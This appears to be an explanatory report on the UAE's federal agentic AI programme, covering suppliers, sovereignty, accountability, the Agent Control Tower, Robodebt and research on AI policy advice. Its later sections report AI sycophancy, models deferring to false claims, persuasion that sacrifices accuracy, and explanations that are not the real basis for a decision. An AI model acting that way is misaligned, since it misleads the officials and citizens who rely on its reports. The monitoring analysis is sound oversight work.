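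Besides attacks, a faulty update could stop degree checks, tax audits and procurement at the same time. If Mira depended on the platform, as CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) predicts, the public would notice too. The government could limit the damage by updating a few entities at a time and keeping a second copy of the platform elsewhere.

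### Who are the 17 partners?

TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan witnesses 17 partners joining UAE Agentic AI ecosystem* named only five of the companies, while Al Bayan named all 17. The official list does not specify what each will supply, so the table gives each company's main business as an indication of what it could contribute.

| Partner | Home | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | AI and computing group |
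| Core42 | UAE | Cloud and AI computing; part of G42 |
| Presight | UAE | Data analysis and AI; part of G42 |
| Inception42 | UAE | AI products; apparently part of G42 |
| Etisalat | UAE | Telecoms and cloud services |
| du | UAE | Telecoms and data centres |
| Moro Hub | UAE | Data centres and cloud; owned by Dubai's state utility |
| SAAL | UAE | Data and AI software |
| Open Innovation | UAE | Software for managing AI computing |
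| Arabic.AI | UAE | Arabic language models |
| EDC | Not stated | Al Bayan gives only the initials |
| Microsoft | US | Cloud, software and AI models |
| AWS (Amazon) | US | Cloud and AI models |
| Google Cloud | US | Cloud and AI models |
| Oracle | US | Databases and cloud |
| IBM | US | Business software and AI models |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for organisations |

Arabic.AI is the only partner whose contribution has been made public in any detail. It will provide Arabic-language AI that suits the government's data and infrastructure, according to its press release, published by Wamda as *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). The release does not give a contract value or specify which entities will use the company's models.

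About a quarter of the 17 partners on the list seem to belong to one group, G42, so there is less competition than there would be among 17 independent suppliers. An entity that rejected one G42 company's offer might find that the next approved supplier also belonged to G42. The group's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of both the President and Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the project.

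The partners also overlap with the companies that will train federal staff: seven of those nine are on the FedAI list.

### Are the models foreign or Emirati?

The agents will probably use both Emirati and foreign models. The government has not named the models, but it has promised leading international ones, and several of its partners sell foreign models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of partners, although the large American cloud companies sell access to models from other developers.

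The UAE has its own model families. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops Falcon. G42's company Inception developed Jais, an Arabic and English model, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chip company Cerebras. The university and G42 released another model, K2 Think, in 2025.

Neither the institute nor the university is a FedAI partner, which is a reason to doubt that the platform will rely mainly on Emirati models. The platform could still use Falcon, Jais or K2 Think, because their developers have published the weights.

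A model can also be only partly Emirati. The first version of K2 Think built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE team improved the model's reasoning, but much of its knowledge came from Alibaba's training. Knowing whether a model is Emirati would be less useful to a ministry than knowing whether the government can run, test and modify it without the original developer's help.

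An Arabic model might read a handwritten certificate from Cairo better than a stronger general model. The ministry could check by testing each model on the same few hundred certificates. FedAI would be valuable if it let entities make such comparisons before choosing a model.

### How much does the UAE control?

A government can control where its data is stored and still depend on others for everything else, but officials use "sovereign" as if it were a single property.

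The target of running at least 90 per cent of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure comes from WAM's summary of the November strategy, which does not define government infrastructure. The term might include servers that the state rents from Core42 or Microsoft. The target is also based on the number of systems rather than how much they are used, so the up to 10 per cent that run elsewhere could include the most heavily used systems.

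Who operates the servers matters as much as where they are. Core42, an Emirati company, already runs a sovereign cloud for the emirate of Abu Dhabi on Microsoft's Azure. It adds its own controls over data but still needs Microsoft to update and repair the underlying software.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant or similar order can require a US supplier to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Abu Dhabi. The supplier can contest an order in some cases. The UAE could protect itself better by encrypting the data and keeping the keys itself, but the text usually has to be readable while a model processes it.

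Using an Emirati supplier reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies made security commitments to both governments.

The next table shows how control varies with the way an agent gets its model.

| Arrangement | Where the data sits | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Open model on state-run servers | UAE | The government |
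| Open model on a US company's servers in the UAE | UAE | Nobody can recall the weights, but the company can stop the service |
| Closed US model in a UAE data centre | UAE | The developer or cloud company |
| Closed US model abroad | Abroad | The developer or cloud company |

A supplier could withdraw its technology. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance. The UAE is more likely to lose access to a model for commercial reasons, since developers regularly retire old ones. A replacement may handle the same degree certificate differently. With an open model, the government can keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

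The UAE has the least control over chips. American companies design most of the advanced ones, factories in Taiwan make them, and the US government requires a licence to export them to the UAE. In November 2025 it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

The federal government's agents would probably need only a small share of that. The government handled 308 million digital transactions in 2025, or about ten a second. If an agent read and wrote 20,000 tokens, or fragments of words, for each one, it would process about 200,000 tokens a second. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the government would need about 200 chips on average and perhaps 1,000 at busy times. Harder cases could require several times as many.

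An export ban would therefore hurt the UAE's ambition to train leading models long before it stopped agents from checking degrees, because chips already in the country would keep working for years. Losing access to a closed model could stop an agent the same day. A tested open model in reserve would do more to keep public services running than another shipment of chips.

### What did the conflict of 2026 change?

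Keeping servers in the UAE also exposes them to attacks on the UAE. During the regional conflict in March 2026, Amazon Web Services reported that drones had struck two of its facilities in the country and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers in the region to back up their data and consider moving their work elsewhere.

Cloud companies normally spread a service across several sites so that a fire or power cut at one doesn't stop it. This works well when failures are independent, but an enemy can attack several sites on the same day.

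The conflict did not visibly change the government's plans. Sheikh Mohammed announced the Agentic AI Project weeks after the strikes, and Amazon's cloud company became a FedAI partner in November. Neither Aletihad's account of the September plan nor Al Bayan's description of the platform mentions the attacks or a backup site. The government may have changed the design without announcing it, since publishing a backup site's location would help an attacker.

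A copy of the systems in another country would be the strongest protection against a wider war, but it conflicts with the aim of keeping them at home. Estonia has dealt with this conflict by keeping copies of important state data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. Luxembourg has granted the site protections like those of a diplomatic mission. The UAE's second site would need chips, models and the software that connects them as well as data, because records alone would not be enough to restart the agents. Until the site was running, employees would have to check the nurses' degrees themselves, so ministries would need to keep enough people who still knew how.

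## Who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake?

Legal responsibility for an agent's mistake probably stays with the federal entity that uses it. Under the December decree-law, an entity keeps its powers when it uses AI, so a ministry could hardly defend a wrongful refusal by blaming the software. It is much less clear how the person refused would prove the mistake, or who would notice if the same mistake had affected thousands of other people.

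Official statements differ on the role of humans. In April, Sheikh Mohammed described AI that works "without human intervention" and can "introduce improvements in real time", the Dubai Media Office reported. In January, Maryam Al Hammadi had said that AI "may inform decision-making" but that the government must strengthen "human accountability", according to the UAE Cabinet. The strategy track's motto also puts humans in the lead.

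These statements are compatible if people set the rules and agents apply them. Responsibility then depends on what those people can see and when they can step in. Real-time improvements would make responsibility harder to assign, because an agent that changed its method on Tuesday might treat Wednesday's applicant differently from Monday's. An investigator would need to know which version handled each case.

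### Three ways to keep a human involved

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every decision. An agent might find that a family no longer qualifies for a benefit, but the payments would continue until an officer had read the file and agreed. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026), which draws lessons from the UAE for India, favours this approach for consequential decisions such as cancelling a benefit or denying a pension.

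Human review takes a lot of staff. An officer with 300 files to approve in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 because of cuts. Even with enough time, officers may not check carefully.

A second arrangement lets the agent decide while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an agent might renew work permits while a supervisor monitors the refusal rate. If the agent handled ten applications a minute and the supervisor took two hours to notice a fault, the agent would have processed 1,200 applications by then. That delay is tolerable for renewals, which a ministry can reopen, but not for decisions that force people to leave the country.

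In the loosest arrangement, a person reviews only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose an agent fines people for renewing their identity cards late and wrongly fines 1,000 of them. If 5 per cent appeal, staff correct 50 fines and the other 950 stand. Many people will pay a small fine rather than spend a morning contesting it, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that an agent is accurate.

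The December decree-law's rule of proportionate human review seems to allow all three arrangements. Much therefore depends on who classifies the risk, since a ministry under pressure to convert services quickly has a reason to call a decision low-risk.

### What does the Agent Control Tower do?

The main safeguard announced for the agents themselves is the Agent Control Tower, which AI minister Omar Al Olama disclosed at a panel discussion in Dubai in October 2026. According to Emarat Al Youm, he said the system records agents' actions and how they reach decisions, so that AI systems and employees can audit them continuously. It is meant to strengthen oversight and reduce the risk of agents deviating from their set path. Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) described Al Olama's announcement as the first time the UAE had revealed the tower.

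A responsible minister has confirmed that the tower exists, but in a discussion rather than in a published regulation. The state news agency's summary of the November strategy, carried by Gulf News, does not mention it. Faisal (2026) wrote in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that agents would run under the tower, which was designed to catch a bad decision "before it does real damage". That claim goes further than Al Olama's reported remarks, because recording an action and auditing it later does not prevent it.

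"Continuous" auditing could mean that AI scans every action and employees see almost none of them. But serious human checking would require relatively few staff. If agents handled half of the government's 308 million yearly transactions and staff examined one in every thousand, staff would review about 154,000 cases a year, or roughly 620 per working day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 15 full-time reviewers. Complicated cases would take longer, but even ten times as many reviewers would be a small number for a government that plans to train 80,000 people.

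If the AI half of the audit uses the same model as the agent, it may misread a document in the same way and approve the mistake. Using a different model would help, and so would having employees check some cases at random instead of only those the AI flags.

No public account appears to explain whether the tower can stop an agent itself or must ask the ministry running the agent to do it. This is probably the most important missing detail, because a minister judged partly on speed has a reason not to pause a faulty agent.

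It is also unclear whether the tower will publish its findings. Outsiders have few other ways of learning about failures. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classed the project as a possible future risk and noted that no harm had occurred. But the monitor relies on news reports, so it would probably miss a mistake that the UAE press did not cover.

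In November, the Cabinet approved another relevant safeguard, the National Zero Trust Security Policy. A zero-trust system checks every request for access, even from inside the government's own network. This could keep a tax agent out of medical records, but it would not stop the agent from drawing the wrong conclusion from tax records it is allowed to see.

### Can the new authority enforce the rules?

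The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which Al Olama chairs, is the closest thing the programme has to a regulator. It has the power to set standards, so it could, for example, require every agent to record the data behind each decision and refuse to approve any agent that didn't.

The Dubai Media Office's announcement of the authority does not mention fines, orders to shut down an agent or complaints from the public. The authority's governing legislation may provide for them, and a body that reports directly to the Cabinet may be able to enforce its decisions without fines.

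The authority's other duties are a bigger problem. It leads the national AI strategy, runs AI-powered data platforms, oversees the design of digital services and is supposed to increase the digital economy's share of national output. If one of those services made a serious mistake, the authority would have to investigate its own work. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls it a "centralised umbrella institution".

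This arrangement has advantages, since the people who set the standards will know how the systems work, and a small country may not have enough specialists for two separate bodies. But each ministry combines the same roles, because the minister's team both deploys agents and chooses the measures of success. Giving the audit to an office with no part in deployment would be a fairly cheap improvement.

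### What can a person do about a wrong decision?

The UAE's general data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, will not help most people who deal with a federal AI agent. Article 2 excludes government data and government authorities that control or process personal data, as well as personal data held by security and judicial authorities.

The exclusion is unfortunate because the law contains the rights such a person would want. Article 18 lets people object to automated decisions that have legal consequences or seriously affect them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and other laws. It also requires a human to review such a decision if the person asks. A customer could use Article 18 to challenge a shop's automated credit decision, but not a ministry's automated refusal of a permit. Even in the private sector the law was slow to take effect, since the government had not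 issued its implementing regulations by late 2025.

In 2026, the new authority absorbed the UAE Data Office, which the government had created in 2021 to supervise data protection, and the December decree-law partly filled the gap by requiring notice and human review. However, requiring a ministry to review decisions is weaker than giving applicants the right to demand a review. The Cabinet could add that right in the detailed controls it has yet to write.

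People can also use the ordinary routes for challenging a government decision, which are to complain to the entity that made it or to sue. Article 102 of the Constitution gives federal courts jurisdiction over administrative disputes between the federation and individuals. A court can cancel a decision that breaks the law, comes from a body without the power to make it, or is a misuse of power. The usual deadline for suing is 60 days from when the person learns of the decision, and a complaint to the entity interrupts it.

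Tax disputes have a separate process, in which a company has 40 business days to ask the Federal Tax Authority to reconsider a decision, and can then go to a disputes committee and finally to court. The committee generally accepts a case only after the company has paid the disputed tax. If an agent wrongly assessed a company's tax, the company might therefore have to pay before the committee would hear its case.

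All these routes are easier to use with an explanation of the decision, but federal law does not appear to give people a general right to one. A notice that AI played a substantial role would not show a rejected applicant that the software had confused her with somebody of the same name, which she might need to know to win.

The November decision to add AI purchasing to the federal financial policies could determine who ultimately pays for an agent's mistake. A ministry might recover its costs from a supplier whose model failed. The applicant should not have to wait for the ministry and supplier to resolve a dispute over costs, or have to know which company built the agent.

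### How do the European Union's rules differ?

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers public authorities as well as companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Governments can create exceptions by law, but those laws must include suitable safeguards.

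An authority might have avoided a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign each one. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automated score can itself count as a decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only recommends refusing a permit, if officials nearly always follow its recommendations.

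The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many that determine access to public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to stop it, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until December 2027. The EU is therefore well ahead of the UAE in writing rights into law, but has a smaller lead in testing them in practice.

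### How did Robodebt go wrong?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test for these safeguards because it needed no advanced AI and involved many officials. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated process to look for welfare overpayments. It claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

Most of the false debts came from income averaging. The welfare agency calculated benefits every fortnight, so a person could properly claim while out of work and stop after finding a job. The tax office supplied income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

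Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would count A$500 of income in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported zero. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$175 for each of them, or A$2,275 in total.

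Before the scheme, staff often checked such mismatches with employers. Robodebt shifted that work to the recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce the records, the system could use the average. The government also removed most of the human checking that had limited the number of cases, and interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

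When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Some early complaints succeeded. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted the results for the people concerned and did not appeal, so no higher court had the chance to make a ruling that bound the government in every case, and the scheme continued. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt to zero before the court could decide the main question.

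Lawyers in the social services department had also warned officials in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended better communication in a 2017 report but did not challenge the scheme's legality. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the lawyers' advice.

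Another recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a case in which the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. The scheme then ended, and the government announced refunds the following year. The scheme was meant to save money, but the royal commission put its net cost to the budget at about A$565 million. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in the first settlement and another A$475 million in a second in 2025. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

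### Which UAE safeguard would catch a similar error?

The UAE's nearest equivalent is the tax-auditing agent launched in May. Nothing suggests that it uses averages, but the example of a hypothetical shop shows what would happen if it did.

The shop sells to tourists and takes 1.6 million dirhams in each of the two winter quarters, but only 400,000 in each of the two summer ones. An agent that compared each quarter with the average of 1 million would wrongly flag 600,000 dirhams of hidden sales in each summer quarter. At 5 per cent value added tax, it would demand 60,000 dirhams for the two quarters that the shop did not owe.

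| Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Limit on replacing official discretion | Probably none, because calculating tax follows fixed rules |
| Approval by a tax auditor | Works if the auditor sees the quarterly sales records, not just the agent's total |
| Agent Control Tower | Works only if it tests the method as well as whether the agent followed it |
| AI and Data Authority | Could reject the method before launch if its standards require testing |
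| Notice that AI was involved | Helps the owner ask the right question, after the demand arrives |
| Appeal | Could cancel this demand, but other shops would have to appeal too |

The tower has the best chance of catching the error once the agent is running, but not if it checks only whether agents follow their instructions. In Robodebt, the instructions were the problem. The software did what its designers intended, so an auditor who compared its actions with its instructions would have found almost nothing wrong.

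A random check against original records would work much better. If a quarter of demands were false, the chance that 50 chosen at random were all correct would be less than one in a million. The reviewers would have to look at the shop's invoices, because another calculation from the same yearly total would only repeat the mistake. A lawyer should also confirm before launch that the law allows the method. Legal advice would have stopped Robodebt if ministers and senior officials had acted on it.

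### Could a central platform correct mistakes faster?

Defenders of the UAE's approach could fairly reply that officials in scattered offices also make mistakes, and that these are hard to find. One clerk may misunderstand a rule for years while a colleague in the next town applies it correctly. Each wrong refusal looks like an isolated case, and the clerk may never have written down the reasons.

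With good central records, the tax authority could search for every demand that used the faulty average. If there were 12,000, it could suspend them all the same day, recalculate them and send refunds without waiting for appeals. The agent would also apply the corrected rule everywhere at once, whereas human offices would need new instructions and training. These advantages could make a well-run system of agents fairer than the offices it replaces.

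Assigning responsibility depends on keeping a log of the data the agent used, the version of the model and the rules in force at the time. The agent's own written explanation would be a poor substitute, because a language model can give a plausible reason that was not the actual basis for its decision. Old databases could leave further gaps, since even a complete log of the agent's actions will not explain why a database gave it a wrong figure. An expert quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* named integration with older systems and transparency in decision-making among the main challenges.

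Robodebt also shows that finding mistakes may be easier than acting on them. The Australian government knew which debts relied on averaging well enough to start refunding them in 2020, but its lawyers had raised the legal problem six years earlier. Better tracing would have sped up the refunds more than it would have reduced the delay before them.

The UAE could reduce that delay by deciding in advance when an agent must stop. For example, if reviewers found that more than 2 per cent of sampled tax demands were wrong, the tower could automatically suspend new demands until staff found the cause. Officials would no longer have to persuade the minister to switch the agent off, and the minister would have to justify restarting it.

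## How good is AI advice on policy, and do people check it?

The government has published no test of the Cabinet AI Advisor, so the best evidence on its likely quality comes from research on other AI systems. The best systems now forecast many events about as well as expert humans. They can also predict the effects of some policies, though less reliably. How much such advice would help a minister also depends on whether the AI tends to agree with whoever is asking and whether the minister can tell good advice from bad.

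Fines for parents who collect their children late from nursery show why this is difficult. When nurseries in Israel introduced them, lateness increased, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as the price of extra childcare. Most people would expect fines to reduce lateness, so an adviser who relied on common sense would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

### Forecasting against expert humans

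Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with them on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about real events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which are often about one-off events and need more judgement.

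The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that this was a frozen baseline. The objection is fair, even though the firm has a stake in the argument.

Contests in which both sides forecast at the same time avoid the problem. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare professional forecasters with AI bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

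Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts on some subjects but worsened them on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours.

### Predicting what a policy will do

Most of these tests are about predicting what will happen, but a minister considering the nursery fines needs to know what would happen with and without them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains why this is harder. The nurseries with the worst lateness may be the most likely to introduce fines, so a forecast of how late parents will be at nurseries with fines could make fines look harmful even if they worked. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems still trailed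 the best superforecasters on these questions.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which can be replayed a thousand times to estimate the true probability of each outcome. In a strategy game, the researchers told each model a true fact about later events and asked it to revise its forecast. When the fact mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction about nine times out of ten, but often by the wrong amount, so on average the new information did not make the forecasts more accurate.

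The same researchers also tested AI models with an epidemic simulator. All 23 models that completed the vaccination questions beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but when there was no vaccine, only seven of the 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations. An AI adviser asked about a new tax would therefore probably do better with access to the finance ministry's economic model.

The models also overestimated how likely rare events were. In a city simulator, they gave average probabilities of between 5 and 30 per cent to events that happened 1.5 per cent of the time. A Cabinet adviser with this fault would give so many warnings about unlikely disasters that ministers might start to ignore them. Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may understate their abilities.

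*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the test closest to the impact assessments expected of the 32 advisers. Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. The models had no internet access, and their training data ended before the results came out.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 predictions about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If parents' collection times had a standard deviation of ten minutes, that would be an error of about half a minute. Most policies in the sample had small effects, so a guess of zero would also have come close. It is fairer to compare the model with simple guesses. Its average squared error was 47 per cent lower than if it had always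 guessed zero, and 39 per cent lower than if it had guessed the average effect in the other papers.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the actual figure was between 75 and 83 per cent.

Vivalt did not ask human experts the same questions, so the study can't show whether a minister would do better asking an economist. The predictions also tended to be more accurate when the study plans were longer, and a Cabinet paper might be much less precise than those plans about who a policy will affect and how to measure the result.

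*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, a 2026 study, had less encouraging results when it used models to predict the outcomes of two real trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. The models did not reproduce how the measures changed people's behaviour, even after extra training on related trials and on a pilot sample. Two trials are a small sample, and imitating individual participants may be harder than estimating an average effect directly.

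*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested AI models on 40 real policies, including the nursery fines. Across four models and several ways of asking, the answers about the fines were right only 39 per cent of the time, although the original study is famous and was probably in the models' training data. Accuracy on the whole test ranged from 68 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.2. Both models are now old, but the gap suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

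### When specialists grade the analysis

Specialists can prefer AI's explanations to those of their colleagues. In a blind test, 16 US law professors chose AI answers to contract law questions over other professors' answers about 75 per cent of the time, according to an abstract on TaxProf Blog. They flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful, against 12 per cent of the professors'. But a policy question, such as whether to fine parents, may not have an accepted answer, as questions from a contracts course usually do. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* similarly says that general AI tests do not fully capture real policy work.

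*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compared how models scored the same policy documents on five themes. One document was the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large online platforms. A model calibrated to a scoring guide that drew on expert advice gave the act 39 points for industrial policy, while four commercial models gave it between 1 and 4. The lower scores may be reasonable, since the act is mainly about competition. But the commercial models' scores for civil and human rights also varied widely, from 29 to 54.

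An article in Tech Policy Press, apparently about the same research, argued that a government agency that chooses an AI supplier also chooses an interpretation of policy. If that is right, the models chosen for the 32 advisers affect which parts of a proposal ministers hear about.

### Does the AI tell ministers what they want to hear?

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It matters more for ministers than for most people because their officials already have career reasons to agree with them. An AI adviser could be a useful exception, but if it also agreed, the minister would have what looked like independent confirmation of a bad idea.

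In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people imagined themselves in personal conflicts where most outsiders thought they were at fault. Some read an AI reply that took their side, and others read one that did not. The replies that took their side made people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

A minister who gets used to an agreeable AI might also become less patient with officials who object. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supports this concern for people in general, though nobody appears to have tested it on ministers.

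Sycophantic advice can still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in 30 decision settings. The AI leaned towards what each person already favoured, but people who started with opposite leanings still ended up closer together. They seem to have learned from the advice and allowed for some flattery. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, its advice narrowed people's differences less.

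An AI adviser can also defer to false claims in the documents it reads. When a researcher falsely told models that analysts agreed a policy had had no effect, accuracy on questions about the direction of an effect fell from 72 per cent to 34, about what guessing among the three possible answers would score. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but a ministry that wants its proposal approved will usually claim that experts support it.

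The government could easily test for both problems by giving the system the same nursery proposal twice, once with a note that the minister supports the fines and once with a note that the minister opposes them. If the recommendation changed, the system would be of little use as a second opinion.

### Do people check the advice?

Experiments have produced different findings on how common automation bias is, and much of the difference may come from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it used online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and a reason to finish quickly.

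The most relevant experiments with officials come from the Netherlands and are reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023). There were three, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no automation bias, meaning that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. But the civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because a scandal had recently broken over the Dutch tax authority's use of one in childcare benefit cases.

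Professional training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that when an AI gave wrong advice on an easy identification task, cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed it about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for members of the public. Both groups had first done practice rounds in which they learned whether their answers were right, and ministers rarely get such quick feedback.

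These results are more reassuring about a tax auditor with an AI tool than about the Cabinet. A tax auditor checks tax returns every day, but a finance minister who votes on an ecotourism policy is not an expert on ecotourism. Like the participants who did worst, ministers will often face an unfamiliar question with little time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. If a minister can accept a recommendation with one tap but has to write a page to reject it, the system will encourage acceptance. Asking for one sentence of reasons in either case would remove most of the difference in effort.

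Rejecting good advice is also a mistake. Suppose an adviser is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A minister who always followed it would be right 80 times. A minister who overruled it on 20 questions chosen at random would, on average, turn 16 right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones, leaving 68 right. Checking helps only if ministers can recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong.

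### How far can AI shift political opinions?

AI can moderately change people's political opinions when instructed to. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in national elections. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

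*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A minister therefore can't assume that an argument is correct because it is convincing.

Bias can also affect decisions about money. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide a city's budget after talking to an AI model. Those who talked to a politically biased model moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. The participants were ordinary citizens, and a minister who knows the subject may be harder to persuade. But the experiments suggest that whoever writes the AI advisers' instructions could influence ministers without changing any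 facts.

### Are 32 advisers better than one?

If 32 people independently estimate the cost of a policy, many of their mistakes cancel out when someone averages the estimates. The mistakes do not cancel if everyone makes the same ones. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, *r*, which is 0 if the advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of advisers is:

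n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the actual number of estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* correlated estimates has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, while the average of *m* independent ones has a variance of v / m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

| Correlation between errors | What 32 advisers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 independent advisers |
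| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Suppose each adviser's estimate of a policy's cost typically misses by 10 million dirhams. The average of all 32 estimates would miss by about 1.8 million if their errors were independent, but by about 7.2 million if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Adding more advisers would hardly help, because at that correlation any number of them would be no more accurate than two independent advisers. If all the advisers were also too optimistic by the same amount, averaging would remove none of that bias.

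The 0.39 in the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured the average correlation among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model clearly beat the majority vote. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

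The pattern also appears in law. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored about 91 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

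Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered hundreds of models, found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Human advisers who read the same newspapers and went to the same universities also share errors, so AI advisers should be compared with a real group of officials rather than with 32 people whose errors are fully independent.

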